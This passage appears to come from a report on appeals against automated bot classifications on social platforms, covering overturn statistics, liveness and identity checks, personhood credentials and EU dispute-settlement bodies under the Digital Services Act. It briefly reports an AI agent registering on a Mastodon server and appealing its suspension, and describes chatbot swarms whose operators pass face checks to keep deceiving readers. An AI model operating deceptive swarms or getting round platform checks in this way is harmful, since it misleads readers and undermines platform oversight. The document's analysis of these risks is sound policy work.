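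PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports an earlier Commission figure of 35%, with about 5.6 million pieces of content restored. That implies about 16 million challenges, a tenth of the later total. The later, lower rate does not show that platforms had become more accurate, because the people appealing and the decisions they challenged may have been different.

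### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform takes 1,000,000 actions against accounts. Users appeal 5,000 of them, and the platform reverses 1,500. The overturn rate is 30%, but those reversals establish mistakes in only 0.15% of all actions, and nobody has checked the 995,000 that weren't appealed.

The table shows what the total could be if the platform decided every appeal correctly, under different assumptions about the actions that nobody appealed.

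| Share of unappealed actions that were wrong | Total mistakes | Share of all actions that were wrong | Share of mistakes that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 0.15% | 100% |
| 1% | 11,450 | 1.1% | 13% |
| 10% | 101,000 | 10.1% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 30% | 0.5% |

All four rows produce the same published statistics. A platform can cite the 0.15% and a critic the 30%, but neither figure is the error rate unless the unappealed cases match the first or last row. People who are sure of their innocence have more reason to appeal, which would make mistakes rarer among the remaining cases. But many wrongly restricted people don't appeal because they never find out, don't understand the notice, or decide that opening a new account is easier. Only a check of randomly chosen actions, including unappealed ones, could show which effect is stronger.

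The overturn rate can also change while the detector stays the same. If bot operators file another 5,000 appeals in the example and the platform correctly rejects them all, the rate falls from 30% to 15%, although the number of wrongly restricted people has not changed. A platform can also lower the rate by rejecting valid appeals, or raise it by restoring accounts whenever anyone appeals. Overturn rates from outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe call for the same caution, and may also include default decisions.

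Meta has given two error rates for its content removals that can't be compared directly because they use different denominators. In January 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Meta had removed millions of pieces of content every day the previous month, and estimated that one or two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes. More recently, Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, according to SmarterArticles. This second figure divides the mistakes by all content instead of by removals. If a platform removes 0.4% of posts and 20% of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes only 0.08% of all posts. Meta also reported a large reduction in mistakes between the two statements, so its accuracy may have improved, but the size of the improvement can't be worked out from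 the two percentages.

### Whether a successful appeal corrects the detector

A successful appeal restores the account but does not necessarily change the detector. Article 20 requires a platform to reverse a wrong decision, but not to fix what caused it. The next scan may flag the account again if it still has the traits that led to the first flag.

Bureaucracy Times, a small news site that covers the US government, reports that Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, banned it twice. According to its article *Truth Social Said Its Bot Detector Mistakenly Banned Us* (2026), the platform first banned the site on 4 September 2026 without naming a rule or a post. The site appealed by email. On 7 September Truth Social apologised, said a bug in its "bot mitigation system" had misidentified the account as a bot, and restored it. That morning the site published a joking post that quoted the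 explanation and ended with "Beep boop". A minute later Truth Social banned it again and sent the same email it had sent for the first ban.

The site infers from the one-minute gap that software was probably involved, but says it can't rule out a manual decision. The identical email is weaker evidence, because a platform may use the same template for every ban. If the same bug caused both bans, the appeal had reversed the first ban without fixing the bug.

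The man in the BBC's report also lost his Instagram account again, hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about his case. Slashdot reports that Meta banned him from Facebook as well this time, then restored his Facebook account two days later. One of the influencers in the Times investigation got his account back and lost it again days later, but Meta gave copyright as the reason for the second ban, so it may have applied a different rule.

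Suppose a platform rescans its accounts every week, and a restored account has an independent 2% chance of being flagged each time. The chance of at least one more flag within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. Real scans are not independent, because an account's behaviour and profile tend to persist. Someone whose habits resemble a bot's could therefore be flagged far more often than this, while most other people are never flagged.

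A platform could avoid repeat mistakes by exempting restored accounts from the detector, but attackers would then have a reason to buy or steal those accounts. It would be safer to exempt only the evidence the user had explained, such as posts made exactly on the hour by a scheduling app. The reviewer could record that evidence so that the detector would ignore it in future. The detector could still flag the account if it suddenly began sending hundreds of identical messages.

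Developers could also add successful appellants to the detector's training data as examples of people, which might help others who behave similarly. But people who didn't know about their restriction or had trouble appealing would be underrepresented in the new examples. Any malicious agent that won an appeal would also be labelled as a person, making the detector more likely to accept similar accounts.

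A platform can find a fault sooner if it tracks appeal outcomes separately for each rule. Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025, according to SmarterArticles. Suppose that 5% of appeals against a spam filter normally succeed, and that the rate jumps to 60% the day after an update. Although the overturn rate doesn't measure how many people the filter has wrongly flagged, the jump gives engineers good reason to suspect the update. They could pause the filter and recheck every account it had flagged since then, including those whose owners never appealed.

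## Proving that an appellant is human

When someone appeals over a post, the reviewer can read the post. In an appeal against a bot classification, the reviewer has to decide whether a person controls the account, and its posts may not show this because a language model can write convincing ones. The appellant has to supply new evidence, usually a phone number, an identity document or a video of their face. A person wrongly classified as a bot may have to give the platform more personal data than it asked for at sign-up.

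Organisations have an extra difficulty. Any administrator of the No Kings page could have filmed their own face, but the video would not have shown that the coalition had put them in charge of the account.

### What platforms ask for

In October 2026 X introduced liveness checks for accounts its systems suspect are bots. Liveness detection is a set of techniques for deciding whether a captured face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor or comes from something like a photograph (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). A flagged user has to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also plans a test in which the user waves a hand at the camera. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes X's description of the trigger, "unusual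 or automated-looking activity", which is too broad for a user to know what to dispute.

Meta uses video selfies mainly to confirm that the person asking for access to an account is its owner, as it explains in *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* Google sometimes asks for proof that an account belongs to a real person before it allows access to certain features, and lists the ways to provide it in *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*.

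| Check | What the user submits | What the system checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| X liveness check | A selfie video, or a Face ID or Touch ID match | Whether a living person is at the device | Unclear |
| Meta video selfie or ID | A video of the face, or an identity document | Whether the face matches photos on the profile | Possible manual review, or another way to confirm identity |
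| Google selfie video | A video in which the user follows prompts | Whether the user is a real person who has not broken Google's rules | A 30-day wait after two failed attempts, though other checks may be available |
| Google phone check | A code sent by text message | Whether the user can receive texts at an accepted number | The user can try another number, including a friend's |

Face ID compares the face in front of the phone with one stored on the phone, and sends the app only the result. X learns that somebody who can unlock the phone is there, without getting a picture of them. Meta's check reveals more, because it ties a face to a profile. When there is a match, Meta's check usually takes about a minute.

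It is also unclear whether someone who fails X's check can reach a person. Meta says only that a failed selfie "may go through manual review", and Google mentions no human reviewer for a failed video. The gaming platform FACEIT, however, lets users open a ticket with its support team after five automated attempts, according to its *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ*.

Contractors such as Persona run many of these checks. When people cannot complete its check, Persona says it does not decide what happens to them and refers them to the business that sent them. If that business offers only an automated form, they have no other way to appeal.

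### A Google suspension in November 2026

On 28 November 2026 a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that he had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding app, which required an identity check. Noah said Google banned the account while he was trying to complete the check.

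Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". It blamed automated systems that look for hijacking and abuse, and said the suspension had nothing to do with his use of AI. It also promised to use text-message verification much more widely, so that more people could lift such suspensions themselves.

A text message is quick and reveals less than a video of someone's face. It would also mean people didn't have to depend on publicity. Noah had a viral post and a direct line to a Google DeepMind employee, but most people, as Sharma notes, have only the appeal form. In a July post on Google's developer forum, *Paying customer blocked by automated False Positive (Antigravity/Gemini CLI)*, another user complained that no human had reviewed their case in the weeks since their first appeal, and that Google had charged them for the suspended service during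 that time.

But recovery by phone fails when the phone number is the problem. In *Sad Story Of My Google Workspace account suspension*, the blogger zencapital describes removing an Australian number in April 2026 before a trip to Britain. The blogger had set up an authenticator app and a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a device, and expected Google to accept those instead. Google suspended the account as hijacked and kept it suspended even after the blogger proved ownership of the account's web domain. Both complaints give only the customer's side.

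Google has reason to be suspicious when someone removes a recovery number, because hijackers change recovery details as owners do. A thief can also try any process that lets owners recover their accounts.

### How often the checks reject real people

The most useful measurements come from *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024). Working with the US General Services Administration, the researchers asked 3,991 people to photograph an identity card and take a selfie on their own phones, once for each of five commercial products. All the participants were genuine, so every rejection was an error.

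The best product rejected 10.5% of them and the worst rejected 53.1%. The other three rejected between 14% and 16%. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a bad photo, as a real user would. But the results leave out people who gave up partway through, who may have found the technology harder to use.

One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Another rejected Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders significantly less often. The best product passed the researchers' test of equal treatment, but the test allowed a wide margin, counting any group with a rejection rate between 6% and 15% as equal.

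These products also compared the selfie with an identity card, so a liveness check alone should reject fewer people. Fatima and colleagues did not separate rejections caused by blurred photos, card checks, face matching and liveness checks. The agency, GSA, planned to find out which step rejected the most people and whether newer or more expensive phones did better.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested liveness checks separately. In an earlier round with 661 volunteers, it set a target of wrongly rejecting only 1% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that performance still varied widely between products in the newer round. Paravision, whose product did well, says the department found higher error rates among older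 people for some active systems, which ask the user to do something. Paravision has an interest in pointing this out because it sells a passive system, which only analyses the image. Google's prompted video and the hand wave that X plans are both active checks.

According to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report*, the department's liveness check accepted all 148 volunteers, both Māori and non-Māori. But the sample was small. If the true rejection rate were 2%, a test of 148 people would still have about a 5% chance of finding no rejections.

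If a platform flagged 10,000 accounts, half of them belonging to people, and suspended everyone who failed the check, it would suspend 50 people at the 1% target, 525 at the rate of the best product in the American study, and 2,655 at the rate of the worst. People who missed the message or refused to take part would add to these totals. A failed check is therefore weak evidence that an account is a bot, and a reason to offer the appellant another way to prove they are human.

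### People who cannot or will not take the test

None of these studies measured how the checks work for disabled people. The American study compared people by age, gender, race and skin tone. A blind person may struggle to centre their face in a frame they can't see, and someone with a tremor or paralysis may be unable to follow a prompt to turn their head or wave. Offering a choice of methods helps, as long as one of them requires neither a camera nor a particular movement.

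The tests also provide little evidence about how the products perform on old or cheap phones. In the newer Homeland Security round, the 1,632 volunteers who tested face matching used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 or a Samsung Galaxy S22, as Mobile ID World reports in *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Even on those phones, only five of the 16 products met all the department's goals.

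Google and FACEIT both suggest borrowing a device. That works for a teenager with a broken screen, but less well for people who share a phone at a hostel or library, because Google limits how many accounts one number or device can verify.

Anonymous speakers face a different problem. Meta compares the video selfie with photos on the user's profile, so it has nothing to compare if a dissident's profile shows only a drawing. Meta asks for consent and deletes the numerical description of the face after the comparison. But it says it may later generate that description again from the same video, so it evidently keeps the video for some time. A person hiding from a government or a violent former partner may give up the account rather than risk the video leaking.

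A face check can also carry an old mistake over to a new account. Google uses the selfie video and government ID to check whether the person has broken its rules before. If it finds a violation on another account, the user must first win an appeal for that account. If Google wrongly penalised someone years ago, and they opened a new account because it seemed easier than appealing, the old decision may block the new account too.

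Google also lets another account holder vouch for the user, who then doesn't have to show their face. If the user later breaks the rules, Google may restrict the voucher's account too. This risk should discourage bots from vouching for each other, but it may also discourage friends. Vouching doesn't help people who know nobody with an account.

### What a pass establishes

Passing a video face check shows that a person was present for a few seconds, but that person may not have written any of the account's posts. The News International reported that X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July. The owner of such an account could film their own face to pass the check, then let the chatbot keep posting.

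One person could also pass a liveness check for many accounts. This matters more for malicious swarms, which deceive people by making a few operators look like a crowd. Ten accounts deceive readers if one person secretly runs them all, even if that person writes every post by hand. To detect this, a platform needs to know whether the accounts belong to different people.

### Personhood credentials

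*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to establish that appellants are human without learning who they are. A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person who has not received another from the same issuer.

The issuer, perhaps a government, first checks that the applicant is a person and has not enrolled before. It could, for example, offer one credential to everyone with a tax number. The holder keeps the credential on a phone or another device. When a platform asks for it, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof that the user holds a valid credential not yet used to open an account on that platform. The proof reveals nothing else. The credential expires or the holder has to confirm it periodically, which makes stolen or lent credentials less useful.

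The platform can recognise a credential it has seen before because the device gives each service its own pseudonym. In one common design, the device stores a secret number *s* and calculates the pseudonym H(*s*, *v*) for a service *v*, where H is a function that is impractical to reverse. A person has the same pseudonym on every visit to a service, so the service can detect a second sign-up. Another service receives an unrelated pseudonym, so the two services cannot tell that they have the same user.

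Adler and colleagues want several credential issuers, so that no single institution controls who counts as a person online. A person could then get one credential from each. If a platform accepts *m* issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open at most *m* accounts. With three issuers, the operator of a 1,000-account swarm would need credentials from at least 334 people.

The proposal's central claim is that AI systems cannot obtain or forge these credentials, because enrolment depends on something that happened offline and the proofs rely on strong cryptography. But an operator who can rent people's credentials does not need to forge them. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that limits of this kind hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share the credentials and automated agents cannot generate them. Participants in Idena, a system that had people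 take tests at the same moment, ended up renting their keys to "puppeteers", according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). Renting still costs money and involves other people, so the limit can make a large swarm more expensive and easier to expose without preventing it.

Adler and colleagues discuss several other risks. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so credentials based on one would exclude many of them at first. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Readers might dismiss what unverified people write, even if verification is voluntary. A platform may also not notice when a verified user hands an account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, but this would bring back the behavioural detection that wrongly flagged people.

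A credential would be better evidence than a selfie for someone appealing a bot classification, because it shows that a distinct person holds the account without revealing their name or face. But it would also make a mistaken ban harder to escape. Today a wrongly banned person can often open a new account, though they lose their followers and history. The proposal lists preventing suspended users from returning this way as a benefit, but the same one-account limit would shut out wrongly banned people until they won an appeal. A platform that adopted credentials would therefore need a better appeal system than it has now. The issuer would need one too, since it could wrongly conclude that an applicant had already enrolled.

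Porcelli wrote in October 2026 that personhood credentials as Adler and colleagues define them had still not been deployed. The closest large system is World, a private project that scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. *BioBind* (2026) describes how a device called the Orb captures the iris, the system checks privately that the iris has not been registered before, and a later face check runs on the user's phone. A draft design would instead run a face check in a sealed part of a cloud server, and that part would have access to the raw images. Some governments have restricted World's data collection, saying it broke local law, though some of those restrictions have since ended.

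Digital identity wallets may give appellants in Europe another way to prove they are human. EU countries must offer residents a free wallet by December 2026, containing identity data unique to each person. Porcelli proposes that the wallet show this data to a single issuer, which would sign anonymous tokens without seeing what it was signing. The user's browser would use one token at each site, and the site would learn only that some person had vouched for the visit.

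The current wallets cannot enforce a limit per person, because users can delete one pseudonym and create another. A state could also stop a person from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data. Porcelli acknowledges that a machine may write a page that a person vouches for.

### AI agents that appeal

Software can now file appeals. On 7 September 2026 jaz (2026), an administrator of the Mastodon server Toot Wales, reported that an AI agent had tried to create an account and appealed against its suspension. The agent wrote that it believed it was "compliant with your policies", listed the activities the policy prohibited and denied each one. It also emailed the server's help line.

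This account comes from one administrator's post, which does not explain how jaz knew that the appellant was an agent. But the appeal was polite, specific and based on the text of the rule, as appeals in a good complaint system should be. The agent may even have been right about the rule it cited. A reviewer who judged appeals by how well they were argued could easily favour a language model over a frightened teenager writing in a second language.

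The DSA gives people and organisations that use a platform the right to complain. An AI agent has no such right, but the person behind it might. If a small business lets an AI assistant run its page and the assistant appeals on its behalf, the business is still entitled to an answer. Rejecting every appeal written by software would also hurt people who use AI to translate or to explain themselves.

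The number of appeals is a bigger problem than how well they are written, especially for a volunteer administrator with only a few hours in an evening. A large company can use software to sort appeals, but its users may then find it harder to reach a person.

### Filing limits, fees and identity checks

Under Article 23 of the DSA, a platform must first warn people who frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints, and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. It has to judge each case individually, looking at how many unfounded complaints the person made, what share of the person's complaints they made up, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. The platform's terms must explain the policy and give examples.

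According to the DSA's recitals, a complaint is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any substantive analysis. This threshold protects ordinary users, because losing an appeal or appealing again after an automatic rejection does not by itself make a complaint manifestly unfounded.

Article 23 offers much less protection against a swarm. If 1,000 accounts each file one well-written complaint, none of them has complained frequently. To invoke the article, the platform would have to treat the accounts as a single complainant, but the appellants dispute that the accounts share an operator. Three people who organised a march together could lose their right to complain because a detector had linked them, before anyone had checked whether it was right.

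Limiting each account to one open appeal excludes hardly anyone, and it stops an agent from filing the same appeal repeatedly. It does little against an operator with many accounts. Limits per internet address or device would catch more of these operators, but would also block people who share an address or a phone.

Fees discourage bulk filing in proportion to the number of appeals. For example, a platform might require a $10 deposit, refund it to anyone who wins, and decide 15% of appeals wrongly. An operator who appealed for 1,000 correctly suspended accounts would lose $8,500 and recover 150 of them, at about $57 each. An innocent person would lose $1.50 on average, but about one in seven would lose both the $10 and the account, and people without a bank card could not appeal at all. A well-funded campaign might also be willing to pay $57 for an established account. In the EU, the DSA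 prohibits such fees for internal complaints.

Identity checks deter operators who don't want to show their faces or documents, but they also exclude the people described above who cannot pass them or would be in danger if they did. TextNow, a phone and messaging app, reduces this problem by making the check optional. A suspended user can verify their identity through Persona for a faster answer, or decline and wait for the standard process, which may include manual review.

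A social platform could adopt the same arrangement, with a personhood credential as another optional fast route. Most appellants would probably choose a fast route, leaving reviewers more time for the rest. The slow queue would contain bots, but also anonymous writers, disabled people and people without a suitable phone, so reviewers could not treat a missing selfie as a sign of guilt. The platform would also have to limit how long appeals could wait in the slow queue, or people who declined the check could appeal without ever getting a decision.

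## Independent dispute settlement in the European Union

A user in the EU who disagrees with a platform's decision can ask an independent organisation to review it, usually for free. Appeals Centre Europe, the busiest of those that publish figures, has disagreed with the platforms in most of the cases it could examine. But it turns away people whose accounts a platform has classified as bots, and in nearly all the account suspensions it accepts, the platform never sends the material the centre needs.

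### How Article 21 works

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act creates these dispute-settlement bodies. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators certify them. To be certified, a body must be independent of both platforms and users, have expertise in some kind of illegal content or in platforms' rules, and not tie its reviewers' pay to the outcome of their cases. Certification lasts up to five years and is valid throughout the EU, though the regulator can limit it to certain subjects, platforms or languages. The user chooses which certified body handles the dispute.

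The EU had eleven out-of-court dispute settlement bodies by September 2026, all free for users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The platform pays the body's fee, win or lose. *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech telecoms regulator CTU, adds that the fee can't exceed the body's costs, and that the body must decide within 90 days, or 180 in complex cases.

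Dispute settlement bodies can review restrictions on content and accounts, as well as a platform's refusal to remove something that a user reported. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their rulings, and users can still go to court.

### One dispute from filing to decision

In March 2025 a TikTok user in Romania asked Appeals Centre Europe, which the Irish media regulator had certified, to review the suspension of their account for hate speech. The case is one of several in the centre's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*.

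To file a dispute with Appeals Centre Europe, a user creates an account on its website and enters the platform's reference number for the decision, or a username and link if the platform gave no number. The Centre's *Rules of Procedure* allow a supporting statement of up to 3,500 characters. Users don't have to appeal to the platform first, though the Centre encourages it. They must confirm that they have not taken the same dispute to a court or another body.

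The Centre then checks that the dispute is within its scope and asks the platform for the content, the reasons for the decision and the date of enforcement. The Centre's home page, *New EU Digital Right*, describes a newer option that allows the user to let the platform reconsider before the Centre reviews the case. If the platform reverses its decision, the Centre closes the case.

The platform has 30 days to send the content. If it doesn't, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. If the disputed post is still online, the reviewer can open the user's link instead.

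TikTok did send the Romanian user's post, which the Centre received in May. The reviewer found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended restoring it and removing the strike against the account. TikTok told the Centre that it had done so.

Reviewers apply the platform's own rules and consider human rights standards in harder cases. They can uphold a removal under a different rule from the one the platform cited, so a user may rebut the original accusation and still lose. Decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026. The Centre has since cut about two weeks from its turnaround time, but the wait is still long for somebody whose business depends on the account.

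### How the Centre arrives at 59%

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. Judging by the Commission's two-year count of internal appeals, users challenge about 3,400 decisions through the platforms' own systems for every dispute that reaches the Centre. By the end of March, the Centre had made 10,285 decisions. Of these, 1,714 overturned the platform's decision after review, 1,193 upheld it after review, and 7,378 were default decisions.

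Its published overturn rate leaves out the defaults:

1,714 / (1,714 + 1,193) = 59%

If defaults count as overturned decisions, the rate becomes

(1,714 + 7,378) / 10,285 = 88%

Neither figure measures how often the platforms were wrong across all 10,285 cases. That rate could be anywhere from 17%, if they were right in every case the Centre couldn't examine, to 88%, if they were wrong in all of those cases.

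The 59% also combines very different disputes. Most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post.

| What the user challenged | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported content left online | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| The user's content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| The user's account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% | Roughly 5,000 |

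The Centre does not publish the last number in the table. It is the total minus the other defaults, and it includes a few disputes about pages and groups. Counting those defaults would raise the overturn rate for suspensions from 35% to about 98%.

The rate after review has since risen to 74% for October 2025 to September 2026, again without defaults, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), which also gives a figure of 43,000 disputes. The rise may not mean that platforms became less accurate, because the mix of disputes also changed. Fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes from April, and in the earlier report the Centre had overturned 80% of the decisions to leave reported scams online, though it had ruled on only 45 such cases.

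### Why suspensions rarely get a review

By March 2026, users had sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts. More than 5,000 were in scope, but the Centre decided fewer than 150 of these (under 3%) after seeing the content. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions.

The 35% overturn rate therefore comes from a small group of cases that the platforms in effect selected. A platform can most easily send material when one clearly offensive post led to the ban. In a Dutch case where the Centre upheld the ban, for example, the post praised throwing a brick into somebody's apartment. Platforms may have made more mistakes in the cases they did not document.

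When a user disputes a suspension, the Centre asks for the account's last post that was subject to a moderation decision within its scope, its chief executive writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026). This works for a user banned after several hateful posts. It probably works badly for bans based on behaviour, but this is an inference, because the Centre doesn't break down the missing cases by the signal that led to the ban.

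Suppose a detector suspends an account for posting at suspiciously regular intervals. No single post broke a rule, so the platform has no offending post to send the reviewer. If it sent the latest post anyway, the reviewer might correctly find that the post broke no rule but still not know whether software ran the account. To decide that, the reviewer would need posting times, login records and perhaps data about similar accounts.

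Some of the Centre's observations fit this explanation. Most of the eligible suspensions were for supposed violations of "account policies", a broader category than posts that break a content rule. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile biography.

But behaviour-based bans can't explain all the missing material. Platforms also failed to send the content in about two-thirds of the disputes over removed posts, and some of the suspensions were for nudity or fraud, which usually involve content too. Poor cooperation or record-keeping must account for part of the problem.

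### Bots and coordinated accounts are excluded

Many people flagged as bots don't even reach a default decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *FAQs* list decisions about an account's behaviour that it cannot review, including decisions that an account is fake or created by a bot, uses automation or scripts, has a deceptive persona, belongs to a coordinated network, or was created to evade a ban. The Centre says these decisions are based on patterns of activity and fall outside the DSA.

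It also excludes technical spam, identity checks and their results, and accounts suspended only because of a link to another suspended account. The last exclusion could affect someone like Fran Soza Martínez, whose podcast lost its Instagram account because it was linked to his disabled Facebook account. He could still try to dispute the original Facebook suspension. The remaining exclusions are hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright, users below the minimum age, child sexual abuse material, decisions more than six months old and users outside the EU. The Centre doesn't cover X.

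As with Article 17, the legal dispute is over whether a penalty for behaviour is a decision about information the user provided. Article 20(1), which also sets the scope of Article 21, has similar wording, and platforms argue that it does not cover such penalties. The ODS Network, a group of ten certified bodies that includes the Centre, rejects that as a general rule in its position paper *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026). It says the argument has already excluded thousands of cases.

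The Network holds that the law covers behaviour that consists of sharing information. For example, if a platform suspends someone after several strikes for individual posts, a dispute settlement body can review each post. The Network accepts that the law does not cover other cases, including logins from blocked devices, tools that get around a platform's security, and coordinated inauthentic behaviour detected through signals other than content.

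Under this test, a charity suspended for scheduling its posts would have a better case than the No Kings page, because posting, unlike reading, is sharing information. The answer for three marchers who shared the same petition might depend on whether the platform had compared their links or their devices, and they would have no way of knowing which it had compared.

The test is also circular in effect, because a platform's finding that a wrongly flagged person ran a fake account can prevent a review of that finding. The Network proposes requiring platforms to prove, with evidence specific to the case, that only signals other than content led to the penalty. It reproduces a refusal that merely cites policies on "account integrity and authenticity", and points out that Meta has no single policy by that name. Case-specific evidence would let a body deciding whether it can hear a case see at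 least some of the grounds for calling the account a bot.

The Centre's published exclusions are broader than the Network's position supports. For example, the Centre refuses all disputes about impersonation decisions, while the Network argues that bodies can review such decisions because impersonators use names, pictures and posts to mislead people.

If the platforms are right about Article 20(1), people penalised for their conduct also lose the right to make an internal complaint that can't be decided by software alone. But Article 20 requires a platform to reverse a penalty that the user's conduct does not warrant, which supports the Network's view that the law does not exclude conduct altogether.

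### Other bodies and compliance

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that User Rights, a body based in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. That figure includes default decisions. The rate was 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review. Two employees of User Rights wrote the article with staff from Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in presenting the system as valuable.

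The Centre's 59% is the closer comparison to the 72.1%, but the two bodies handle different mixes of platforms and disputes. Missing material is a problem for both. In cases about restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, it based 66% of its decisions on the absence of information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of those rejected because they fell outside Article 21.

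Other bodies publish fewer comparable figures. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, published in eucrim, reports an official count of more than 1,800 cases across the bodies and an overturn rate of 52%, but it is unclear whether that rate includes defaults. Eder and colleagues report that the Hungarian body most often recommended lifting the restriction but rejected cases about suspensions that followed hacking. The Austrian body said a complex process for connecting with platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. The newest Irish body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), reviews suspensions only if the platform imposed them for illegal content, which rules out most bans for automation.

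Platforms differ more in how often they comply than the bodies do in their overturn rates. User Rights measured how often a platform treated the content as the body recommended, including cases where the body agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. User Rights also found that users got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

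Appeals Centre Europe lacks consistent data on what platforms do after its rulings. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by three organisations that report hate speech, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, also found serious deficiencies when it tested platforms' reporting, complaint and dispute procedures. That test concerned illegal content that HateAid had reported, so it provides little evidence about suspended accounts.

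A default decision is particularly easy for a platform to ignore, because it contains no finding that the platform was wrong. But if these decisions were binding, the operator of a swarm could recover its accounts whenever a platform withheld evidence to protect its detection methods. Binding decisions would therefore need either a secure way for reviewers to see that evidence or a different rule for cases where it is missing.

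Filing a dispute helps some users even before anyone rules on it. Platforms reversed their own decisions at this stage in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. The Slovak body recorded such reversals in 16 of its 165 concluded proceedings. In these cases the platform reconsidered its decision, but no independent body determined what had gone wrong.

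### The platforms' objections

Platforms have several reasons for resisting the system. The technology industry association CCIA Europe argued in its *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that the DSA did not define good faith or specify how much information platforms had to share. It warned that sending user data to bodies without adequate safeguards could conflict with data protection law. It also worried that bodies with different levels of expertise would reach inconsistent decisions and that users would pick the body most likely to favour them.

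YouTube raised the privacy objection itself in October 2025, when the Centre criticised its lack of cooperation. A spokesperson replied that the Centre had not put in place the safeguards YouTube needed to share user data, according to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since finalised a data-sharing agreement, but between October 2025 and September 2026 Google, which owns YouTube, sent the Centre only two of the more than 850 pieces of content it requested. The lack of safeguards may have been a real obstacle, but agreeing on them did not solve the problem.

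Privacy is a more serious problem in bot cases because evidence of coordination includes data about other people's accounts. The ODS Network argues that data protection law already lets platforms share the information a dispute requires, but its examples are mostly posts and their context, such as the video someone commented on. Sharing a list of 400 accounts that a detector flagged as similar would be harder to justify, and the list would be useful to an attacker if it leaked.

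Money is another source of conflict. Sullivan and colleagues argue that a fee structure meant to encourage quality now rewards bodies for handling more disputes, and they call for an empirical study. According to RTÉ, the Centre started with a one-time grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and now relies on fees that platforms pay for each case. Its reviewers' pay does not depend on how they decide, but the Centre still earns more if it takes more cases.

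Free disputes could also attract abuse. If a body charged platforms €100 a case, an operator who filed for 1,000 suspended accounts could cost a platform €100,000 without paying anything. CCIA Europe suggested a small fee, refunded to users with legitimate claims, and coordination between the bodies to identify mass campaigns. The Centre's rules allow it to charge users €5, though it currently doesn't, and to reject repetitive or abusive disputes. Its refusal to hear bot cases protects it from many such filings, but also excludes people whom platforms have wrongly flagged as bots.

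### The best-practice talks

Platforms, dispute-settlement bodies, national regulators and the Commission spent much of 2026 discussing how to make the system work. In its May position paper, the Network asked regulators to confirm that disputes about shared information are in scope and that a platform must give specific grounds for refusing to take part. The Network was also negotiating with the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry association, on a list of the material that platforms should send for each type of case.

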